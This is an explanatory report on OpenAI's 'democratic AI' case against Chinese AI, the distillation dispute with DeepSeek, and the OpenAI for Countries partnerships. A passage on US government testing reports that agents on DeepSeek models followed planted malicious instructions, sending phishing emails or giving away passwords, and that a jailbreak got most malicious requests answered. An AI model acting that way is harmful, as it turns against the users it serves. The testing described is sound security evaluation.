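# OpenAI for Countries, Stargate UAE and OpenAI's case against Chinese AI

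## What does OpenAI mean by "democratic AI", and what does it ask for in its name?

Since 2024, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has told governments that the world must choose between "democratic AI", which the United States and its allies would lead, and authoritarian AI, which it identifies mainly with China. Based on that argument, it has asked Washington for favorable laws, financial support and wider export markets, and has offered other governments data centers and local versions of ChatGPT.

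On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A day later OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the venture intended to invest $500 billion in the United States over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first funders.

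R1 alarmed Washington because it cast doubt on US export controls, which require a license to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and the controls were supposed to hold Chinese developers back. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US lead was about three months, rather than the 18 that some in the industry claimed. The committee also accused DeepSeek of sending users' data to China and of building on stolen American technology. OpenAI had made a similar charge about the technology.

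### The definition and its history

On May 7, 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with national governments. At the launch, OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI developed and used in keeping with "long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: people choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments do not use it to amass control, and a free market ensures competition. The examples do not include elections, courts or public control over AI companies, though OpenAI said it wanted to explore "global democratic input" into AI.

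An AI system from any country could pass or fail these tests of conduct. But OpenAI added that partnering closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI, which ties the term to one state. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*, questioned this link at a time when he believed democracy was faltering in the United States.

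Before OpenAI defined "democratic AI", its chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted it with authoritarian AI in a Washington Post article of July 25, 2024, which Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, quotes at length. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power, and that "there is no third option". He warned that such states could build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. He called for a US-led coalition with better security, far more data centers and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new bodies to set global norms. Previewing the article for Axios (2024), he complained that government was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants".

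OpenAI turned the article into a program on January 13, 2025, a week before R1 came out. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), which the company calls its Economic Blueprint, grants users and developers their freedom in exchange for following common standards and answering for breaches, and says governments must not use AI to threaten other states. The May version dropped both conditions. The Blueprint also added the argument that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and that whatever the United States failed to attract would flow to projects with Chinese backing. By June the company was making the case to Europeans too, warning in OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) of China's progress with an "autocratic version of AI".

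### Five requests to the White House

OpenAI made its fullest statement on March 13, 2025, when Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, sent the White House a 15-page proposal for its AI Action Plan. His argument has two main premises. The first is that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that R1 shows that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The second is that whoever supplies a country's AI infrastructure also shapes the values that come with it, so America must get other countries to adopt its AI, which he calls "winning diffusion", as well as restrict China.

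Lehane's main example is DeepSeek, which he calls "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He argues that Beijing could compel the company to manipulate its models, which makes them a risk in critical infrastructure, as equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei was. He also says that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that its models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property. He offers no evidence of state control, and the only outside source he links in the passage is a post on model security by the network company Cisco. The warning about user data applies much more to DeepSeek's own service than to a copy of the model that a business runs on its own machines.

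Lehane draws five requests from these premises. He says they derive from the Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, update it, so OpenAI wanted most of them before R1 existed. That does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to check how much each one depends on the argument about China.

One request is for preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March 2025, and Lehane proposed that companies that volunteered to work with federal testers should be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. The connection to China is that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This may justify a single national rule but not a voluntary one, since Congress could bind every model sold in the country, including Chinese models.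 Any company facing fifty legislatures would want preemption, regardless of who its foreign rivals were.

OpenAI's proposals on export policy depend most on these premises. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but admit many more countries to the first, end the caps on how much computing power a country could buy, and coordinate bans on Huawei chips. If infrastructure does carry values, selling widely is the logical course. But Lehane also uses the language of a sales plan, calling everyone but China and its few allies the "Total Addressable Market" and countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails" the "Serviceable Addressable Market". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described global expansion as one key to making OpenAI's massive investments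 pay off.

The tiers also leave the meaning of "democratic" unclear. A country enters the first tier by committing to democratic AI principles and posing little risk of passing chips on to China. The second tier is only for countries with a record of letting chips leak. An autocracy that keeps its chips secure and is not allied with China does not clearly fit any tier, unless a promise about how it will use AI is enough for the first. This makes it hard to place the United Arab Emirates, which hosts OpenAI's first project abroad under the program.

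On copyright, Lehane asked the government to defend the view that training AI on protected works is "fair use", which needs no permission from the owner. He argued that Chinese developers will use the data anyway, and that if American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". The assumption that American companies would lose access is weak, because a company that loses a fair use case can still buy licenses, so the choice is often between free data and paid data. The argument about China also adds urgency to a request OpenAI needed to make regardless, since it was then defending lawsuits by The New York Times and by authors over this question. Lehane also proposed that the government weigh in on "ongoing litigation" where it sees principles at risk.

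The infrastructure request covers tax credits, loans, government commitments to buy computing power, faster permits and a law to expand power lines and gas pipelines. It is connected to the first premise, since computing capacity matters in a contest over AI. The claim that idle capital will otherwise go to Chinese projects is much weaker, because investors could also choose European or Gulf projects, or something other than AI. As a partner in a $500 billion building program, OpenAI would gain from cheaper capital and faster permits even without competition from China.

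Lehane's last proposals concern government adoption. He wanted federal security approval for AI tools, which took 12 to 18 months, to move closer to the one to three months he gives as the commercial standard. He also wanted quicker clearances for AI laboratories and money for custom models trained on classified data. These proposals have only a weak connection to China, which has ambitious adoption targets of its own, but they would obviously benefit a company selling to the government. Under the definition of democratic AI, governments may not use AI to amass control. That restriction should apply here too, but Lehane proposes no limit on what American agencies may do with the models they buy.

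### How the premises hold up

China's government stated its ambition in 2017, when it published the 2030 goal. To measure the gap between American and Chinese AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from its rival Anthropic, on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, published the main results on September 30, 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks.

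The differences in security were large. CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users, from their assigned tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the leading American models, and in simulation some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is good evidence for Lehane's complaint about harmful instructions.

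Political bias was measurable but smaller. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for DeepSeek's V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. The model's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. So values do travel with a model, as OpenAI says, but this bias looks small for a government in Latin America or the Gulf.

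CAISI is not entirely neutral, since the White House had directed it to evaluate Chinese models and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its later work is harder to read as advocacy. In 2025 the center found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though about eight months behind the American frontier in capability.

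The security weakness also varies among Chinese models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, resisted every publicly known hijacking attack CAISI tried, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it helped build working exploits when no one stated a bad purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. This mixed record suggests that much of what CAISI found in 2025 was due to one developer's poor security engineering, which has little to do with authoritarian rule. None of these tests shows whether Beijing directs what DeepSeek builds.

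On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies choose these models for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no comparable open-weight alternative. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives three examples. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor on a model from Moonshot, and this became public only when an outside developer noticed.

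The chairmen share OpenAI's alarm. Like Lehane, they compare the models to Huawei equipment, and they report that state funds and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers sell at a loss. IANS adds that a Chinese military tender called for DeepSeek's models, though an army's use of a downloadable model does not prove the state controls its maker. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies will always ignore security for a lower upfront price. Experts in the Chinese state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

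These findings only partly support OpenAI's second premise. Chinese models are spreading, as Lehane predicted, but he expected Beijing to spread them by coercing countries that need AI tools and infrastructure money. The companies in the House inquiry downloaded them. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk to user data. DoorDash said it would need six months to replace one embedded model but could drop most of the others almost at once, which makes them easier to replace than a telephone network. If companies choose models for their price and openness, the remedy is a better American open-weight model. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) linked them to the same democratic mission, but fifteen months later the chairmen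 still saw a gap in the market.

### Safety rules and the change of tone in 2026

Critics have long objected that talk of a race weakens safety rules, because any duty placed on an American lab can then be seen as helping China. Lehane's submission gives them an example by listing state AI laws among China's "strategic advantages". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that Altman's July 2024 agenda contained no concrete safety proposals. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an undertone in his article that Washington should let the industry regulate itself.

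The critics can also point to California's SB 1047, the bill Lehane named as a burden. It would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols before release. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* charges that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, which he did, and later proposed several of the same measures as its own ideas. The article concedes that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state doing the regulating.

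The closest OpenAI has come to answering this objection is to change its position. Its policy agenda of June 3, 2026 supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to report on catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI (2026) also asks Congress to make CAISI's evaluations of the most capable models compulsory, whereas Lehane had wanted them to be "purely voluntary". It still wants federal law to preempt state laws, but only once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Two days earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no single company should shape the future of AI. These changes answer much of the objection in practice, but they leave open what OpenAI would do if a binding rule slowed it down relative to a Chinese rival. OpenAI could argue for speed on the grounds that CAISI's results suggest a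 world running on the least guarded models would be less safe, but that argument supports strong American rules as much as American speed.

The agenda does not mention China, export controls or copyright. The meaning of "democratic" has also changed. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, uses the word to refer to public institutions that oversee AI companies, which the 2025 examples had left out.

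When OpenAI does still mention rivals, it talks about capacity. This shift began on October 27, 2025, when Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House about an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. On May 26, 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress about "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff on which the government could run the newest models. He compared it to the national petroleum reserve. The letter refers to "adversaries" without naming any, and still includes a line about helping other nations build on democratic principles.

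Across these texts, the contrast with China has become milder and has shifted from the values inside a model to the power and chips needed to run it. OpenAI's requests have changed less. In 2026 it still asks for public support for computing infrastructure and government use of its models, much as it did in 2025, but it says less about Beijing. This is some evidence that the requests never depended on the contrast with China, though it may partly reflect the audience, since there is less reason to discuss China in a domestic safety agenda than in a plan for winning a race. By November 2026, the House chairmen were making the Huawei comparison in terms close to those Lehane had used twenty months earlier.

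## Did DeepSeek train its models on OpenAI's?

In January 2025, days after R1 came out, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. This accusation is part of OpenAI's case against Chinese AI. Politicians and commentators have since treated four claims as one: that DeepSeek took OpenAI's outputs, that this broke OpenAI's terms of use, that it was legally theft, and that it explains R1's performance. The evidence for the first two is much better than for the last two.

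### How distillation works

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. In the form that Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training adjusts the student to reduce this loss at each step:

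L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. For example, if a text begins "The sky this morning is" and only three words can follow, the teacher might give "blue" 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "pink" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss is then −(0.6 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.4), or about 1.20, compared with 0.90 for a perfect match. Training therefore raises the student's probabilities for "blue" and "grey" and lowers its probability for "pink".

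An outsider who pays to use a commercial model usually sees only the text. If the teacher writes "blue", the student's loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises "blue" at the expense of both other words. It lowers "grey", even though the student's probability for "grey" was already too low. With enough samples this error averages out, because the teacher writes "grey" about three times in ten. That is one reason an outsider needs a lot of text. Over a whole answer, the loss is the ordinary one for training a language model on any document:

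L = −Σₜ ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. For an outsider, then, distillation is normal training on text generated by another model, so it is hard to detect in the finished student model.

Developers often use distillation openly. Google distills its larger Gemini models into cheaper ones, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models based on other companies' open models. The dispute is about using a competitor's closed model without permission.

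R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. Both models reason in writing, but OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users. Users could still see the final answers, and *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) suggests these showed enough steps to help train a rival. An outsider could also ask a model to explain an answer afterwards or to grade another model's work. None of these methods reveals the original reasoning, with its false starts and corrections, so a model trained on o1's answers would still have had to learn much of that behavior some other way.

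### How the accusation grew

OpenAI was cautious at first. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but in its public statement, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), it said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke on Fox News of "substantial evidence" but described none of it. OpenAI declined Fortune's request for details.

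The most specific information at the time came from anonymous sources. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, noticed in the fall of 2024 that people were extracting a large amount of data through the interface OpenAI sells to developers. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The timing fits, since o1's preview had just come out and R1 followed in January. But Bloomberg's sources did not say which models these people had queried or what happened to the data.

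OpenAI's language was firmer a year later. On February 12, 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a letter titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which made the accusation part of its wider argument about China. OpenAI asserted that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation" (quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*) and that accounts associated with them had disguised their access. Defense One (2026) quotes a more guarded line about activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" American models.

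Bloomberg's report on the letter, as carried by the Taipei Times, includes no count of queries, no dates and no account records. It also describes the purpose as training R1's successor. The letter is therefore better evidence of what DeepSeek's staff were doing than the 2025 statements are, but it adds less about R1 itself. Some readers ignored the difference. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", and a Washington think tank titled its brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

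Eleven days after the letter, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, who had used Claude to do reasoning tasks, grade answers, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would not be censored.

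Anthropic explained in general terms how it had identified the companies, but it published no logs and gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity. It also used its findings to argue for export controls, which it had long supported. Still, a second company with its own records had described similar behavior, and 150,000 exchanges could be a substantial part of a training set for reasoning.

The US government adopted the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The memo named no companies, but a State Department cable to diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Kratsios offered to share the underlying intelligence with American developers rather than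 the public. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the copied models do not match the full capabilities of the originals.

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory on September 8, 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had queried. For DeepSeek, these were four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. The agencies claimed that DeepSeek had used the outputs to make training data for models including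 R1.

That claim bears directly on R1, but not every model on the list could have been used to train the original release, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1. Without a date for each model, a reader cannot tell which outputs DeepSeek had in time. Press accounts of the advisory describe methods and targets but no logs or matching training data that an outsider could check.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop describes Chinese officials as tacitly encouraging the practice without directing it. Both claims are weaker than Lehane's March 2025 description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled".

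### The Chinese defense

DeepSeek has said V3, the model it developed into R1, learned from web pages, and that the company did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In accompanying documents, DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports.

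The training method gives this denial some support. DeepSeek first built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Automatic checks rewarded the model when its answers to mathematics and coding problems were right and in the required format. This stage needs no examples of another model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of "cold-start" examples of readable reasoning and applied more reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and combined them with other material into a new training set. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that was later updated, puts this set at about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

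OpenAI's outputs could still have entered DeepSeek's training at several points, including V3's web data, the cold-start examples and the non-reasoning part of the 800,000 samples. V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites this as a sign of large-scale distillation. Yusuf Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. But people have posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online, and any model trained on the web will absorb some of it. DeepSeek's word "intentionally" leaves room for this. V3's mistake therefore does little to show whether DeepSeek copied deliberately or crawled the web carelessly.

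Peer review does not settle the matter either, because reviewers do not audit a company's servers. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher who criticized the Nature article called for structured documentation of training data and independent audits. An audit could compare DeepSeek's training files with OpenAI's usage records. Neither company has made its records public.

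The Chinese government entered the dispute later, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. China's commerce ministry replied on July 27 that the charges "lack factual basis" and amount to "AI hegemonism". It argued that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones and sometimes lead them. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off access to them. CSET, Toner's center, noted in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied the alleged distillation while calling distillation a widespread practice.

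The timing of releases is weak evidence either way. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, so a short gap between releases does not rule out copying. Mahmood argues that Chinese models stay consistently a few months behind because their developers copy, but limited access to chips or slow leaks of research ideas could also produce a steady lag.

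After the September advisory, the ministry said much less about Chinese achievements and more about American motives. It called distillation a "neutral" method and warned of countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the full text, published in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry also accused American companies of abusing their market position by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements.

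The ministry is right that American companies distill too. But Chinese developers publish their open-weight models for others to use, while OpenAI sells access to a closed service on conditions. An American company that distills an open Chinese model within its license breaks no agreement. The complaint about unfair terms is more relevant, but it concerns whether OpenAI's restrictions are justified, not whether a company broke them.

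### What the evidence supports

DeepSeek very likely took outputs from American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies have all reported it, and Toner, who warns against blaming Chinese progress on theft, finds "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distill American models. The evidence is weaker that DeepSeek took OpenAI's outputs before January 2025, when they could have helped the original R1. For that period, the public evidence is mainly Microsoft's suspicions, reported anonymously, and the advisory's undated list. Deliberate copying is the more likely explanation, given what DeepSeek's staff reportedly did later, but nobody has published proof.

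If DeepSeek did take the outputs to train a rival model, the easiest of the remaining claims to accept is that it breached OpenAI's terms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that this kind of use broke their terms, and the disguised access suggests that the people involved knew they were not welcome. But if DeepSeek collected ChatGPT's answers from public web pages and never agreed to OpenAI's terms, it did not breach them.

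Breaking a contract is different from theft, and the legal basis for calling distillation theft is uncertain. Toner says that recreating a competitor's training data could "potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Just Security's article favors sanctions but calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs qualify as trade secrets. It says a charge of unauthorized computer access may fit better, because of the fraudulent accounts. Distillation also does not copy a model's parameters, which are needed to run the original.

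In April 2026, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorize sanctions against companies that extract models' capabilities, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In 2025, an expert had asked Congress to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Such measures would be less necessary if existing law clearly covered the conduct.

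The claim that distillation explains R1's performance has the least support. R1-Zero already reasoned well before DeepSeek added the cold-start examples, although V3's training data might already have included some of OpenAI's outputs. Even Mahmood estimates that DeepSeek's original effort probably involved a few accounts and a few thousand samples. Those samples could have made R1's output easier to read and saved its developers time, but they are a small amount of text to account for the whole model. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much it helps.

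The September advisory is the main evidence on the other side. The agencies may know more than they published, and their claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese strategy may be right for some companies in 2026, but that does not show it was true of R1 in January 2025. The agencies are more persuasive when they point out that DeepSeek's widely cited training bill of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. If OpenAI's model supplied useful examples, the real cost included money OpenAI had spent building that model.

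The answer also affects OpenAI's argument about the race with China. Lehane used R1 as evidence that China can overtake the United States by its own efforts. That evidence is weaker if Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, because they would then be fast followers whose progress would slow if American companies could protect their models. If DeepSeek needed little help, R1 supports Lehane's warning, but much of the complaint about copying is weaker.

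### Is OpenAI being hypocritical?

In its letter, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. Many writers, artists and news publishers say much the same about OpenAI, which trained its models on copyrighted work without their permission and asked Washington to defend the practice as fair use. After Anthropic made its accusation, Musk said Anthropic itself was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

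Just Security's article replies that scraping the web is not the same as using thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. The second difference is important because a novelist can realistically make OpenAI pay, while OpenAI would struggle to collect damages from a company in China. The first difference is less clear because, as the article acknowledges, American labs often scraped websites in ways that may have violated those sites' terms.

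This affects what OpenAI can fairly call the practice, but not whether DeepSeek took the outputs. OpenAI's two positions are compatible if fair use settles the copyright question and its objection to DeepSeek rests on contract and deception. But because OpenAI defends learning from other people's work without permission, it cannot easily object to others learning from its outputs in itself. It can still object to lies about who was using its service and ask the government to help stop them.

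## What does OpenAI for Countries offer, and what have countries received?

A government that accepts OpenAI's argument about democratic AI can act on it by joining OpenAI for Countries. When OpenAI launched the program in May 2025, it said many countries wanted "their own Stargates" and offered them a five-part package. It aimed to pursue ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase.

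### The offer

OpenAI would help each partner country build data centers within its borders, which would support the country's control of its data. It would provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, which it expected to improve health care, education and public services. It promised to keep strengthening the security of its models and the sites that run them. OpenAI and the partner would both put money into a national start-up fund. The partner would also invest in the global Stargate project, and therefore in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership".

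The announcement includes no prices and no rule for dividing the costs. Governments would co-invest in the infrastructure, according to CADE's *OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries to promote democratic AI worldwide*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. OpenAI did not say who would pay for the version of ChatGPT offered to citizens. It explicitly committed its own capital only to the start-up fund. A country that wants data centers at home must also help finance OpenAI's expansion elsewhere.

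These terms suit rich states best, but three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would also work with countries that could not afford a multibillion-dollar data center. "It's not just about having capital," he said (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*).

OpenAI promised to do all this "in coordination with the US government". That government can block many of the data centers because its export controls cover the chips they need. CADE says OpenAI would work with American officials to determine where it could deploy its technology. OpenAI announced its first partnership, with the UAE, the same month. It did not link to the program's guiding principles from the launch page until September 12, 2025.

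### Counting the partnerships

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) listed partnerships with 11 countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. By that count, OpenAI passed its goal of ten in about eight months. Singapore, Malta and Chile have since brought the total to at least 14. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago joined an education program but were not among the 11.

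The count is lower if a project has to include what OpenAI had called "formalized infrastructure collaborations", because only six of the 11 entries involve new computing capacity (Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom). No entry mentions a partner investing in Stargate sites elsewhere, although MGX of Abu Dhabi had funded Stargate before the program began. No entry mentions OpenAI putting money into a national start-up fund either. Greek and Italian start-ups instead get mentoring and credits for OpenAI's technology.

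The British data center project stalled within seven months. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the data center company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and as many as 31,000 over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused the project until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the project rested on a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions without creating enforceable duties.

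In July, the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). IT之家's Chinese summary of the investigation, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), says there is no official record of either OpenAI or Nscale meeting the local authority. Unnamed sources told the Guardian that the British government had rushed the companies together because it wanted a major announcement for President Trump's visit. OpenAI responded by repeating its April statement. But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so energy costs alone do not explain the pause well.

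In South Korea, the most specific commitment is to supply OpenAI with memory chips. OpenAI says Samsung and SK hynix plan to increase production of these chips for its models, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. OpenAI's memorandum with the science ministry covers the evaluation of opportunities for data centers. In Singapore, by contrast, OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to a partnership centered on an applied AI lab, according to the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

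Estonia has the clearest results. OpenAI says every secondary school there has ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, and that more than 60% of teachers use it weekly. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month. These two agreements come closest to the promised ChatGPT for citizens, but Estonia's is for schools and Malta's provides a standard product.

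The table shows the main partnerships. OpenAI itself reported the status of those with Norway, Germany, South Korea, Estonia and Australia in January 2026, without saying which agreements are binding. Its January list did not include India, although OpenAI names India and the United States as leaders in total users.

| Country | Date | Type | Binding? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2025 | Data center, education | Agreement with G42 and other companies | Four more deals with Abu Dhabi in November 2026 |
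| Norway | 2025 | Data center | Not stated | Listed as a partner, January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Data centers | Memorandum of understanding | Paused in April 2026, no restart date |
| Germany | 2025 | AI tools for government agencies | Not stated | Planned, January 2026 |
| South Korea | 2025 | Data centers, memory chips | Memorandum with the ministry, separate company agreements | Data centers planned, January 2026 |
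| India | – | – | – | Not on the January 2026 list |
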